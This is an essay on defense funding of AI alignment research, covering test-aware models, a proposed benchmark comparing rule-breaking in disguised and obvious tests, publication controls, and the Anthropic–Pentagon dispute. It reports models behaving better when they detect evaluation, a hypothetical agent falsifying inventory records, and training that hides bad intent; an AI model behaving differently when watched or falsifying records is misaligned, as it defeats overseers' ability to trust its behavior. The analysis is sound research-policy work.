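Alignment researchers want to know why some models behave better when they detect a test, and how to train a model that behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation. The figure for its predecessor was below 10 percent, according to CNAS. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

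Part of this question would fit a request the Defense Innovation Unit made in March 2026. The unit, which helps the department buy commercial technology, sought a system for assessing new models "against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released", according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

An alignment group might therefore offer to build a benchmark for logistics agents. It would include a copy of a depot's ordering system realistic enough that agents rarely recognized it as a test. Each agent would do the same tasks in this copy and in an obvious test, and the group would measure how often it broke a written rule in each, such as a ban on editing inventory records. An agent would pass only if its two rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

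Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 20 of 1,000 obvious tests and 60 of 1,000 disguised ones. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2.3 to 5.7, so the agent fails. If another agent broke the rule 2 percent of the time in both settings, the testers would need about 1,500 trials of each kind to rule out a difference of more than one percentage point. The proposal would also need a limit on how often an agent may break the rule in either setting, since an agent that broke it 6 percent of the time in both would show no difference.

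| Part of the alignment question | In the defense proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much does behavior change under test? | The difference between two measured rates | Survives, with a clear threshold |
| How does a model recognize a test? | A check that the disguise works | Survives in part |
| Why does training produce the difference? | No deliverable | Mostly lost |
| Does the model have the right aims? | A list of forbidden actions | Lost |
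| What if a model can see through any disguise? | Outside the benchmark | Lost |
| Does a military setting change behavior? | Part of every disguised test | Gained |

Alignment research would gain from a defense partner because university groups would struggle to build a convincing military environment without one. CNAS says that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave, and it suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models trained on them.

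The most serious loss is the question about causes. A contractor that only wants its agent to pass could train it on the benchmark until the difference disappeared, and nobody would know whether the agent had become trustworthy or just better at spotting disguises. Similarly, CNAS warns that developers who train away signs of bad intent in the reasoning a model writes before it answers may only teach the model to hide them.

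The choice of funder affects how much of the research question is lost. A 6.1 (basic research) project could keep the question about causes, and the first AI Forge list included a direct question about agents that recognize tests. A proposal to build a benchmark for a named user would probably have to drop the question about causes.

### Alignment theory on a scientific-discovery program

DARPA has funded some alignment theory without any visible rewriting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formally defined the value alignment problem. It opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

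Their solution is to leave the robot uncertain about its purpose. They describe a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what earns it. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the person wants, and the person a reason to teach it.

In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip to the person and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that the person preferred staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 0.02 less than two staples, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A person who knows that a machine is learning should therefore sometimes act differently from an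 expert working alone, and a machine that assumes it is watching an ordinary expert will misinterpret those actions.

In the acknowledgments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit DARPA's Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery (SIMPLEX) program. They also list contract N66001-15-2-4048 with the Defense Sciences Office, which is part of DARPA, so the two entries may refer to the same money. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI, and two research centers also provided support. A National Science Foundation fellowship supported Hadfield-Menell.

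The researchers gave no amounts, and the list doesn't show whether they would have written the paper without DARPA funding. The case still shows that defense money could support openly declared alignment theory, since they named value alignment in their first sentence and mentioned no military use. As with the XAI contract that supported the research on editing facts in GPT models, this seems to have worked because the terms let university researchers pursue their own questions.

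The theory also deals only with one person who knows what they want, a limit that matters for a military. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives only as an interesting extension. A staff officer, a commander and the civilians near a depot would be such a group.

### The dispute over military alignment work

Some people would oppose this research even if DARPA gave the researchers complete freedom. They argue that unreliable AI is hard for a military to use, so making it reliable helps the military do more harm. One commenter replying to the LessWrong question *Would it be good or bad for the US military to get involved* feared aligned artificial general intelligence as much as unaligned, depending on who controlled it. Rorvig, another critic, wants the field to redefine alignment as moral conduct, because an obedient system can still take part in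 much of the harm people worry about.

Defenders of the work reply that armed forces will build and buy AI whatever alignment researchers do, and that if the researchers abstain, the systems will be worse and more dangerous to the people near them. Recent events give this reply some support. Soon after the government shut out Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI cited similar limits but relied on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them. Anthropic's refusal did not keep frontier models out of the military, although it may have influenced the terms.

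The reply is hard to reconcile with AE Studio's original argument. Abstaining might slow a military down if it cannot field misaligned systems, but a military that will field them anyway doesn't have to pay for alignment research. The January strategy suggests the second possibility, which strengthens the case for taking part but weakens the case that defense money will reliably fund that research.

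Defenders also tend to treat the amount of military AI as fixed. CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main constraint on military use of AI, so better alignment would lead to more use. Suppose research cuts serious failures from 10 to 2 in every 10,000 tasks, and the military responds by assigning AI ten million tasks instead of one million. Failures would rise from 1,000 to 2,000. The military might gain far more from the extra work than it lost to failures, but the people harmed might not share in the gain.

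The objection also has weaknesses. An unreliable weapon doesn't make a government more peaceful, and it may hit the wrong target. Bogosian argues that nobody has made a clear case that robotic weapons would increase total casualties, though he admits he can't show they would reduce them. Critics who want AI to have firm moral principles would need a way to instill those principles and check that the AI had adopted them, which is also alignment research. If the results are public, hospitals and civilian AI companies can use them too.

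A method that makes an agent follow any order more faithfully is most useful to whoever gives the orders. Research on whether an agent behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching could also give a test official grounds to refuse a dangerous system. A researcher with doubts about military work could reasonably accept defense money for the second kind of project and decline a contract to make a targeting agent more obedient.

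## What classification and publication control cost

A researcher who takes defense money to study how agents behave unobserved will want other people to read the results. US rules provide five degrees of restriction: fundamental research, pre-publication review, controlled unclassified information, export control and classification. The middle three often apply together. Officials make the main decision about restrictions before the research begins, so a team can learn most of what it needs from the call for proposals.

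### From open research to classified research

The rule for open work comes from *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan signed in September 1985 as National Security Decision Directive 189. It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. If national security requires control over the results, the funding agency must classify them. The agency must consider whether to classify before it makes an award and review its awards periodically afterward. It may not restrict how researchers do or report unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

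The directive followed a National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a lot of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities and open science were a minor source. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide, since Congress can pass new ones.

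According to *Militarily Critical Technologies List*, the Defense Department soon proposed its own working definition, which would count academic research in categories 6.1 and 6.2 as fundamental. An alignment group with a 6.3 contract can therefore expect more difficulty arguing that it should be free to publish.

Pre-publication review is the next degree of control. Under Gunning's call for XAI proposals, if DARPA liked a proposal that was not fundamental research, it would either help the team rewrite the work plan or require written approval for every paper and talk. DARPA would also require approval if the results were likely to reveal the performance of military systems. A university subcontractor could still do fundamental research under a restricted main contract, and its papers would be exempt from review. This arrangement is useful for an alignment group that wants to partner with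 a defense company.

Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect it. The Defense Department now writes its contracts so that projects containing such information do not count as fundamental research, according to the National Academies' *Confucius Institutes at U.S. Institutions of Higher Education* (2023). A team that accepts one protected data set from a supply depot may therefore lose its freedom to publish.

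Export controls require a license to send certain technical information abroad, and showing it to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory can count as an export. Universities rely on an exclusion for fundamental research. *The Goal Protecting Fundamental Research* (2001), from the university association COGR, describes this exclusion. A project that no longer counts as fundamental research loses that protection too.

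Only officials with special authority can classify information. They choose among three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret) according to the damage they expect from disclosure. Readers need a clearance and a work-related reason to see classified information, and they have to use approved rooms and computers.

### The letters on a defense document

The defense office responsible for a technical document decides who may have it and marks it with a distribution statement, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Distribution Statement*. The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023). There are six statements, each identified by a letter.

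| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office or a higher authority approves |

An office can use statement A only after an official has cleared the document for public release. For statement B or C, the office has to give a category of reason and the date of its decision, and anyone else who wants a copy must ask that office, according to the *Guide to Marking Documents* (2023) from DTIC, the department's technical information center. Export control once had its own letter, but since 2012 it has been one of the reasons an office can give for statements B to E, according to DTIC's *Distribution Statements for Use on Technical Documents, Journals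 Articles and Conference Proceedings*. Statement F mostly appears on classified documents, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoD Distribution Statements Definitions*.

Another permitted reason, "vulnerability information", matters particularly for alignment. As listed in DTIC (2018), it covers non-public data about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, including warfighting infrastructure. An official could reasonably apply it to a report that alignment researchers would want to read, such as one finding that a logistics agent falsifies its records when it thinks nobody will check.

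### One interpretability result under three regimes

Suppose a university team uses an openly available language model to build an agent that keeps inventory records for a supply depot. The researchers find a pattern of internal activity that appears just before the agent falsifies a record. A detector trained on this pattern catches 90 percent of the falsifications and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest entries. The researchers do not know whether other models have the same pattern, or whether a model could learn to falsify records without producing it.

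If the project is fundamental research, the researchers publish the paper, the code and the data. A group in Zurich tries the detector on a larger model and finds that it now flags 15 percent of honest entries. An AI company sees both papers and tests a modified version of the detector on its own model.

Now suppose the team used a real depot's orders, which the department protects, and the responsible office chooses statement D, citing export control. A doctoral student from India may have to leave that part of the project. An American AI company with a defense contract can get the report but has to keep it from many of its engineers. The Zurich group never learns of the detector, so the problem with larger models may go unnoticed until a contractor happens to test one.

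In the third case, the team tries the detector on an agent that intelligence analysts use. An official classifies the results, so the student cannot put them in a thesis. The company's few cleared employees can read the report but cannot describe it to the people who train the company's models.

| | Open (statement A) | Controlled (statement D, export control) | Classified (Secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
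| Read | Anyone | Defense staff and approved US contractors | Cleared people who need it for their work |
| Check | Anyone with a suitable model | The same contractors, if somebody pays them | Cleared specialists with approved computers |
| Extend | Anyone, including students | US teams, usually under another defense contract | Another classified project |
| Reuse | Any developer, within the software license | Defense systems; other uses need permission | Classified systems |

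People inside the restricted regimes can still read everything outsiders publish. A cleared team could therefore use the Zurich group's later work to improve its detector, while the Zurich group would get nothing back.

### Patent secrecy in the Second World War

It is hard to measure how much research secrecy prevents, because nobody can count the papers that would otherwise have been written. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied this effect using the roughly 11,200 secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued during the Second World War. An order suspended the patent application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention, on penalty of up to two years in prison. Inventors could not appeal. Any one of four reviewing agencies could trigger an order, but all four had to agree to lift it. On November 30, 1945, the Patent Office canceled nearly all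 the remaining orders at once.

Gross first compared each firm's patenting before and after the war in every field where it had received at least one secrecy order. He also calculated the share of the firm's wartime applications in that field that became secret. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a firm patented in a field at all if all of its wartime applications there had been secret rather than none.

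| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27.0 | −30.4 | −24.5 |
| Without wartime government research contracts | −39.6 | −38.2 | −25.5 |
| With such contracts | +11.9 | +8.8 | +2.6 |
| Small, with fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67.0 | −64.6 | −40.1 |

The estimated effect on government contractors is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the other firms, the effect lasted at least ten years after most of the orders had ended. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it more likely that they did less research, because a simple switch to trade secrets should have shown up most among large firms.

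He also measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. A direct comparison would mislead, because reviewers had picked out important inventions. Secret patents received about 2.6 more citations than others of the same type and year, against an average of 4.6. But the mass cancellation meant that an application from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross could therefore compare two gaps:

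effect of shorter secrecy = (S₁₉₄₅ − N₁₉₄₅) − (S₁₉₄₀ − N₁₉₄₀).

S is the share of secret patents from a given year that any later patent cited, and N is the share for similar patents that reviewers had left open. If long secrecy was no more harmful than short secrecy, the result should be about zero. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those from 1940. In an estimate covering all firms, the 1945 secret patents received roughly 1.65 times as many citations as the 1940 ones. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years later, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Among contractors, Gross again found no detectable effect.

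In a smaller test, Gross searched the product catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents turned up, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

Secrecy also helped keep inventions from spreading, as the government wanted. Gross tracked 1,143 new word stems from patent titles, and those from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945.

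### How far the patent results apply to AI

The wartime comparison fits best for people without government contracts or clearances. Wartime contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain why others kept building on their work. Cleared AI researchers could probably build on one another's results too. But most people who train frontier models, and most alignment researchers, are in the same position as the wartime firms without contracts.

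Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A secrecy order took away an inventor's chance to make money, whereas few interpretability researchers depend on patents. Orders also came as a surprise, while a DARPA team knows the terms before it signs. Patent examiners added most of the citations, so the counts show that later inventions were related to the earlier ones, but not that anyone had learned from them.

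The speed of AI research could make secrecy either more or less harmful. Secrecy delayed patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average. An AI method delayed that long might be published after the models it was designed for had gone out of use. But so many people now work on AI that someone else might rediscover it within months. Gross's study is good evidence that secrecy reduces follow-on work by outsiders, but his percentages should not be used to forecast the size of that effect in AI. The study also cannot show how many errors outsiders would have found, which may matter more in alignment than the number of later papers.

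### The cryptography dispute

In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published a paper that introduced the principles behind modern encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was used to having the subject to itself. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) and *Keeping Secrets* (Stanford Magazine, 2014) describe what followed.

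In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and warned that such papers might break arms-export law. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but advised against letting graduate students present their papers at a symposium that October, because a long court case would be harder on them than on a professor. Hellman spoke while two of his students stood beside him, and the government took no action.

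In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device designed by George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, and lifted it that June after protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals that Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had submitted to the National Science Foundation, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The foundation funded both, but it required Adleman to submit any results that might need classification and wait up to 60 days before publishing. Rivest's university, MIT, refused that wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other researchers.

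The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but the proposal had no support. The agency then hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal restraints, according to Diffie and Landau (2002). The committee proposed a voluntary system instead:

1. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal.
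2. It would reply promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
3. An author who disagreed could appeal to five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal could ignore the advice.

Davida, a committee member, dissented. He feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory and doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about real systems. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The system collapsed after about a decade because civilian uses of cryptography had multiplied.

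The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers worked partly because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the papers. A single large machine-learning conference now accepts thousands of papers, and no agency could read them all closely. Voluntary review might still work for a narrow subject, such as methods for planting backdoors that survive safety training.

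The NSA also had influence beyond reviewing papers. The Office of Naval Research agreed to coordinate grants with it, according to an internal history cited by Stanford Magazine. The NSA also pressed IBM to shorten the key in a planned national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Because each bit doubles the number of possible keys, an attacker had only 1/256 as many keys to try as with the original design. Hellman and Diffie criticized the standard openly but failed to change it. A funder can likewise reject an alignment proposal without restricting anyone's speech, and outsiders may never know why.

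Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. After spies stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that in hindsight he would have asked how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies as well as the government. In the 1970s he had worried about the foreign messages his agency would no longer be able to read, and had given less weight to the harm weak civilian security would do. An official deciding whether to release a method for detecting deceptive AI agents could make the same mistake, because the advantage of keeping it from a rival is easier to see than an accident that releasing it might have helped a company avoid.

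### What alignment research loses

The usual reason for controlling a technology, that militaries often benefit when a rival lacks it, applies poorly to alignment. If a Chinese or French company trains a powerful agent that hides its errors, those errors may also harm people in other countries, so the United States gains something when that company can use an American detector. That gain isn't guaranteed, because the same detector might make a rival's military agents more dependable. But a method that finds hidden aims helps prevent accidents wherever developers use it, and an American distribution statement limits it to a small share of the world's developers.

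The exclusion of foreign researchers begins well before a project becomes secret. The Department of War has used a decision matrix for security reviews of fundamental research proposals since June 2023, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*. The latest version, *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), appeared in March. Certain international collaborations and co-authored papers can now affect a researcher's eligibility for funding, according to Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*.

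Pressure on universities increased in the summer of 2026, when the Department of War ordered 30 of them to examine foreign collaborations it had identified, end the problematic ones and report by August 31 to remain eligible for federal research money. Bennet (2026) reported the order on August 18 in *Department of War Directs 30 Universities to Audit Foreign Research Ties*.

The government's concern is legitimate, since a foreign military can send people to collect research. But these reviews cover research that anyone will be able to read, so they mainly affect who does it, and alignment is a small field with many of its specialists outside the United States. A professor may decide it is safer to turn down a good co-author in Beijing than to explain the paper to a reviewer two years later. Nobody records such decisions, so the harm they do is even harder to measure than that of a secrecy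 order.

Secrecy about failures also distorts the evidence that remains public. Suppose contractors test a detector on 20 military agents and it works on 12. If officials withhold the eight failures as vulnerability information and release the successes, outsiders see a detector that worked 12 times out of 12. They might adopt it for a hospital or a power company without knowing that its success rate was 60 percent. This could happen even if every official followed the rules and had good reasons. Publishing only the totals would remove much of the distortion without revealing which agents the detector failed on.

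Outsiders also need to check claims of failure. If a defense office announces that a company's model is unsafe but classifies the evidence, the company cannot repair the fault or contest the finding, and other researchers cannot tell whether the test was sound.

### When secrecy is worth its price

Some alignment findings are themselves dangerous. To test whether safety training removes a backdoor, researchers first have to learn how to plant one that survives. An attacker may learn how to get past a monitor from a paper explaining why it missed an agent's bad behavior. Developers of ordinary software can often fix a flaw before the researcher publishes. That may be impossible with an open model, because the developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the general finding but withholding the working attack is a reasonable compromise, though it leaves other researchers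 with less to check.

Secrecy can also give researchers evidence they would not otherwise see. A commander is unlikely to share the records of a failed mission if they will appear in a journal. Those records might show how an agent behaves when communications fail or an enemy feeds it false data, conditions that no university laboratory can reproduce well. SABER should produce such evidence because its red team works on site among people with clearances.

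AI companies would probably not give CAISSI versions of their models without safeguards if it might pass them on. An alignment researcher who insists on publishing everything may be limited to weaker, openly available models. A partly secret study of a frontier model could be more valuable than a fully open study of a small one.

These arguments justify restricting particular facts, such as the details of an attack or the name of a failed system, but rarely a whole project. CLARA's requirement that teams open-source their software shows that a defense program can make openness the default. In the depot example, the university could develop its detector on invented orders as fundamental research, and a defense contractor could test it on the real orders and report the error rates.

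Any restriction should also have an end date. During World War II, officials found it safer to leave a secrecy order in place than to lift it, and reviewed few orders until victory was near. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 limited each order to one year unless an agency asked to renew it, and gave inventors a way to appeal. An alignment group negotiating a restricted contract could ask for the same two terms, along with permission to publish its failure rates.

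## What mission demands cost

A research team can keep full publication rights and still work for years on questions it would not have chosen. Defense officials set the problems, measures of success and deadlines in the call for proposals, and they often want a military user waiting for the result. Researchers adjust their plans to these terms before they apply, so officials seldom have to forbid anything.

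Suppose a logistics command finds that its supply-depot agents overstate their stocks. It offers money for software that halves the error within 12 months, with a demonstration every quarter. A team could investigate why training produces agents that overstate, or it could build a filter that corrects the figures afterward. The filter might meet the target by the second demonstration, so most teams would propose it. The research on training would then go unfunded, even though the command never ruled it out.

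The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy sets a faster pace than that. Leaders of its seven priority projects must demonstrate progress to two senior officials every month, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes an instruction to manage "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". These projects deploy AI, and basic research can move more slowly. But an officer who has to report progress every month is a poor partner for a team studying whether safe behavior survives half a year of further training.

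Critics of military funding argue that even basic research money steers researchers. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) compares the Defense Department's calls for proposals over time and describes the line between basic and applied research as a "flexible tether" that lets academics avoid thinking of their work as lethal while keeping them attached to military aims. The calls are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what researchers did with the money. For example, the team that used an XAI contract to edit facts in GPT models was doing work far removed from DARPA's call.

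### Open and specified topics at the Air Force

The best measurements of what a funder loses by writing a narrow call for proposals come from small companies. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied the Air Force's part of a federal program that pays small businesses for applied research. Conventional topics in the program name the product the Air Force wants, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open topics, which let companies propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

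Evaluators scored both kinds of proposal the same way, on technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force then funded proposals from the top of each ranking until the money ran out. Companies just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it, apart from having the award, so comparing their later outcomes shows the award's effect (a regression discontinuity design). The main sample contained 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award.

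For each outcome, Howell and colleagues estimated the effect of winning a conventional award, β₁, and the additional effect if the topic was open, β₂. One outcome was whether the company later won a defense contract outside the small-business program, which they treat as a sign that the military had adopted its technology. Here β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so

effect of an open award = β₁ + β₂ = −8.6 + 20.0 = 11.4 points.

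That is a large gain, since only about 17 percent of the sample won such a contract.

| Later outcome | Effect of an open award, in percentage points | Effect of a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | +11.4 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Venture capital | About +12 | None |
| Any patent | +8.9 | Negative, but weakly significant |
| Highly original patent | +7.0 | None |
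| Further awards from the program | None | Positive, but weakly significant |

The open awards achieved this with less money, about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine.

Open topics also attracted different companies, which were more likely to have venture capital already. To separate this difference from the effect of openness, Howell and colleagues examined 507 companies that had applied to a conventional topic before they tried an open one. Winning an open award still raised their chance of a defense contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7. The effect on venture capital was no longer significant after they controlled for age, size and technology. Within the conventional program, awards in loosely worded topics led to more patents than awards in narrow ones, where winning reduced patenting.

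The estimate for defense contracts has a wide confidence interval, and a later contract may not involve the technology the first award funded. Under the most pessimistic assumptions Howell and colleagues tried, unmeasured differences between applicants could explain about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital. Rathje also worked for the Air Force.

Alignment researchers have further reasons for caution, because the program funds no basic research and its open topics let applicants choose only the technology. Winners still had to look for an Air Force partner who might buy it. The paper's example of success is Anduril, a military technology company that received its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in contracts by 2023. The study therefore supports letting researchers choose their own methods, but it can't show what happens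 when they also choose the problem. DARPA's AI Forge lets teams choose their methods and part of the problem, with some premises fixed in advance.

The awards that made further awards more likely produced no measurable innovation, which should worry anyone looking for a long-term host. The Air Force regards repeat winners as a failure because some companies live on these awards without selling anything to the military or anyone else, though a research group that needs steady money for twenty years might envy them.

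### Forman and Kevles on Cold War physics

Historians have argued for decades about whether military money changes the direction of a whole science. The military supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in the United States in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman reported in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020). Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money turned American physics toward military uses, and that physicists who thought they were freely pursuing basic research had only "the illusion of autonomy".

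Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that physics has no natural course to be diverted from, because physics is what physicists do, and that has always depended on their circumstances. He argued that if industry or private foundations had funded American physics instead of the military, it would have been different but no closer to a natural course.

Stuart Leslie's history of MIT and Stanford during the Cold War is closer to Forman's view. As *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) summarizes it, military priorities pushed research in directions that a more traditional university would not have chosen. That is hard to prove because the military paid for nearly all academic physics, leaving almost no independently funded physicists for comparison. The military's share of funding also overstates how closely it directed the work. According to Physics Today, half of what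 the Office of Naval Research spent on research and development in the 1950s went to nonmilitary research, mostly at universities.

The same magazine describes a later case from the historian Benjamin Wilson, who argues that in the early 1960s, the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light interacts with matter. The case could support both Forman's view, because a weapon prompted the research, and Kevles's, because the research produced a new field of physics.

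Forman's view predicts that alignment researchers with defense funding will drift toward containing, monitoring and testing the agents that a military wants to use. Fewer will ask why training produces bad goals, or whose intentions an AI system should serve, and most will describe the change as their own choice. On Kevles's view, alignment need not lose anything, because it has no settled program to abandon. A question that mainly interests intelligence agencies, such as how a model can keep secrets from some people without learning to deceive its operators, might become a central part of the field.

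Kevles's reply works better for physics than for alignment. Physicists can study whatever in nature interests them, but alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve. If they become excellent at containing agents but nobody learns to tell what an agent is aiming at, the field will flourish without solving that problem. Kevles is still partly right, because researchers disagree about which parts of the problem matter most, and anyone who complains of distortion has to say what the undistorted program would be.

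The dispute should also be easier to settle this time, because philanthropists spend enough on AI safety that alignment researchers outside defense programs can serve as a comparison group. A funder could copy the Air Force study by comparing what applicants just above and just below the cutoff are working on five years later.

### "Responsible AI" in the January strategy

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and for several years its officials discussed bias, reliability and human control under the label "responsible AI." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the phrase a different meaning in the January strategy. Under it, the department would no longer use models with ideological "tuning" that interfered with truthful answers, and would avoid models whose usage policies might limit lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity"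 within 90 days, to be used as a main criterion in buying AI.

Parts of this are defensible. A model that slants its answers in any direction is unreliable, and voters can remove a president but not a software company's policy team. The objectivity benchmarks could also help alignment researchers, who want to know whether a model reports what its own evidence supports. The benchmarks would be less useful if officials decided the right answers to politically disputed questions.

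The speed of the change was a problem for research groups. A team that had spent three years describing its work as responsible AI, because the department used that term, found in January that the term meant something else, even though the work itself might not have changed. In June the White House added another test, calling for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Researchers who study how to make a model follow its operator could cite that language in a proposal, but those who study when a model should refuse could not.

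### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The department's dispute with Anthropic shows what can happen when a supplier wants its model to keep refusing some uses. The military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In January 2026 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed mainly about who had the right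 to decide how Claude could be used.

On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The government also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

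The government argues that a commander cannot depend on software whose maker reserves a veto. MeriTalk reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that sides with the Pentagon, stresses the uncertainty such a veto creates during operations.

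Anthropic says the government is punishing it for disagreeing. It also argues that the legal principles affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes, according to Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The department could have bought another company's model, and it did sign with OpenAI. The supply-chain risk designation goes well beyond declining to buy because it also reaches other contractors.

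Two courts reached different results, partly because they were interpreting different laws.

| | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
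| Result | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The government won, two votes to one |

The California judge called the record supporting the government's actions "slim". She found that the designation was also an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the department's concern that people might die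 if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law also required malicious intent.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department may exclude Anthropic under one law but not the other. Contractors have to remove its products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

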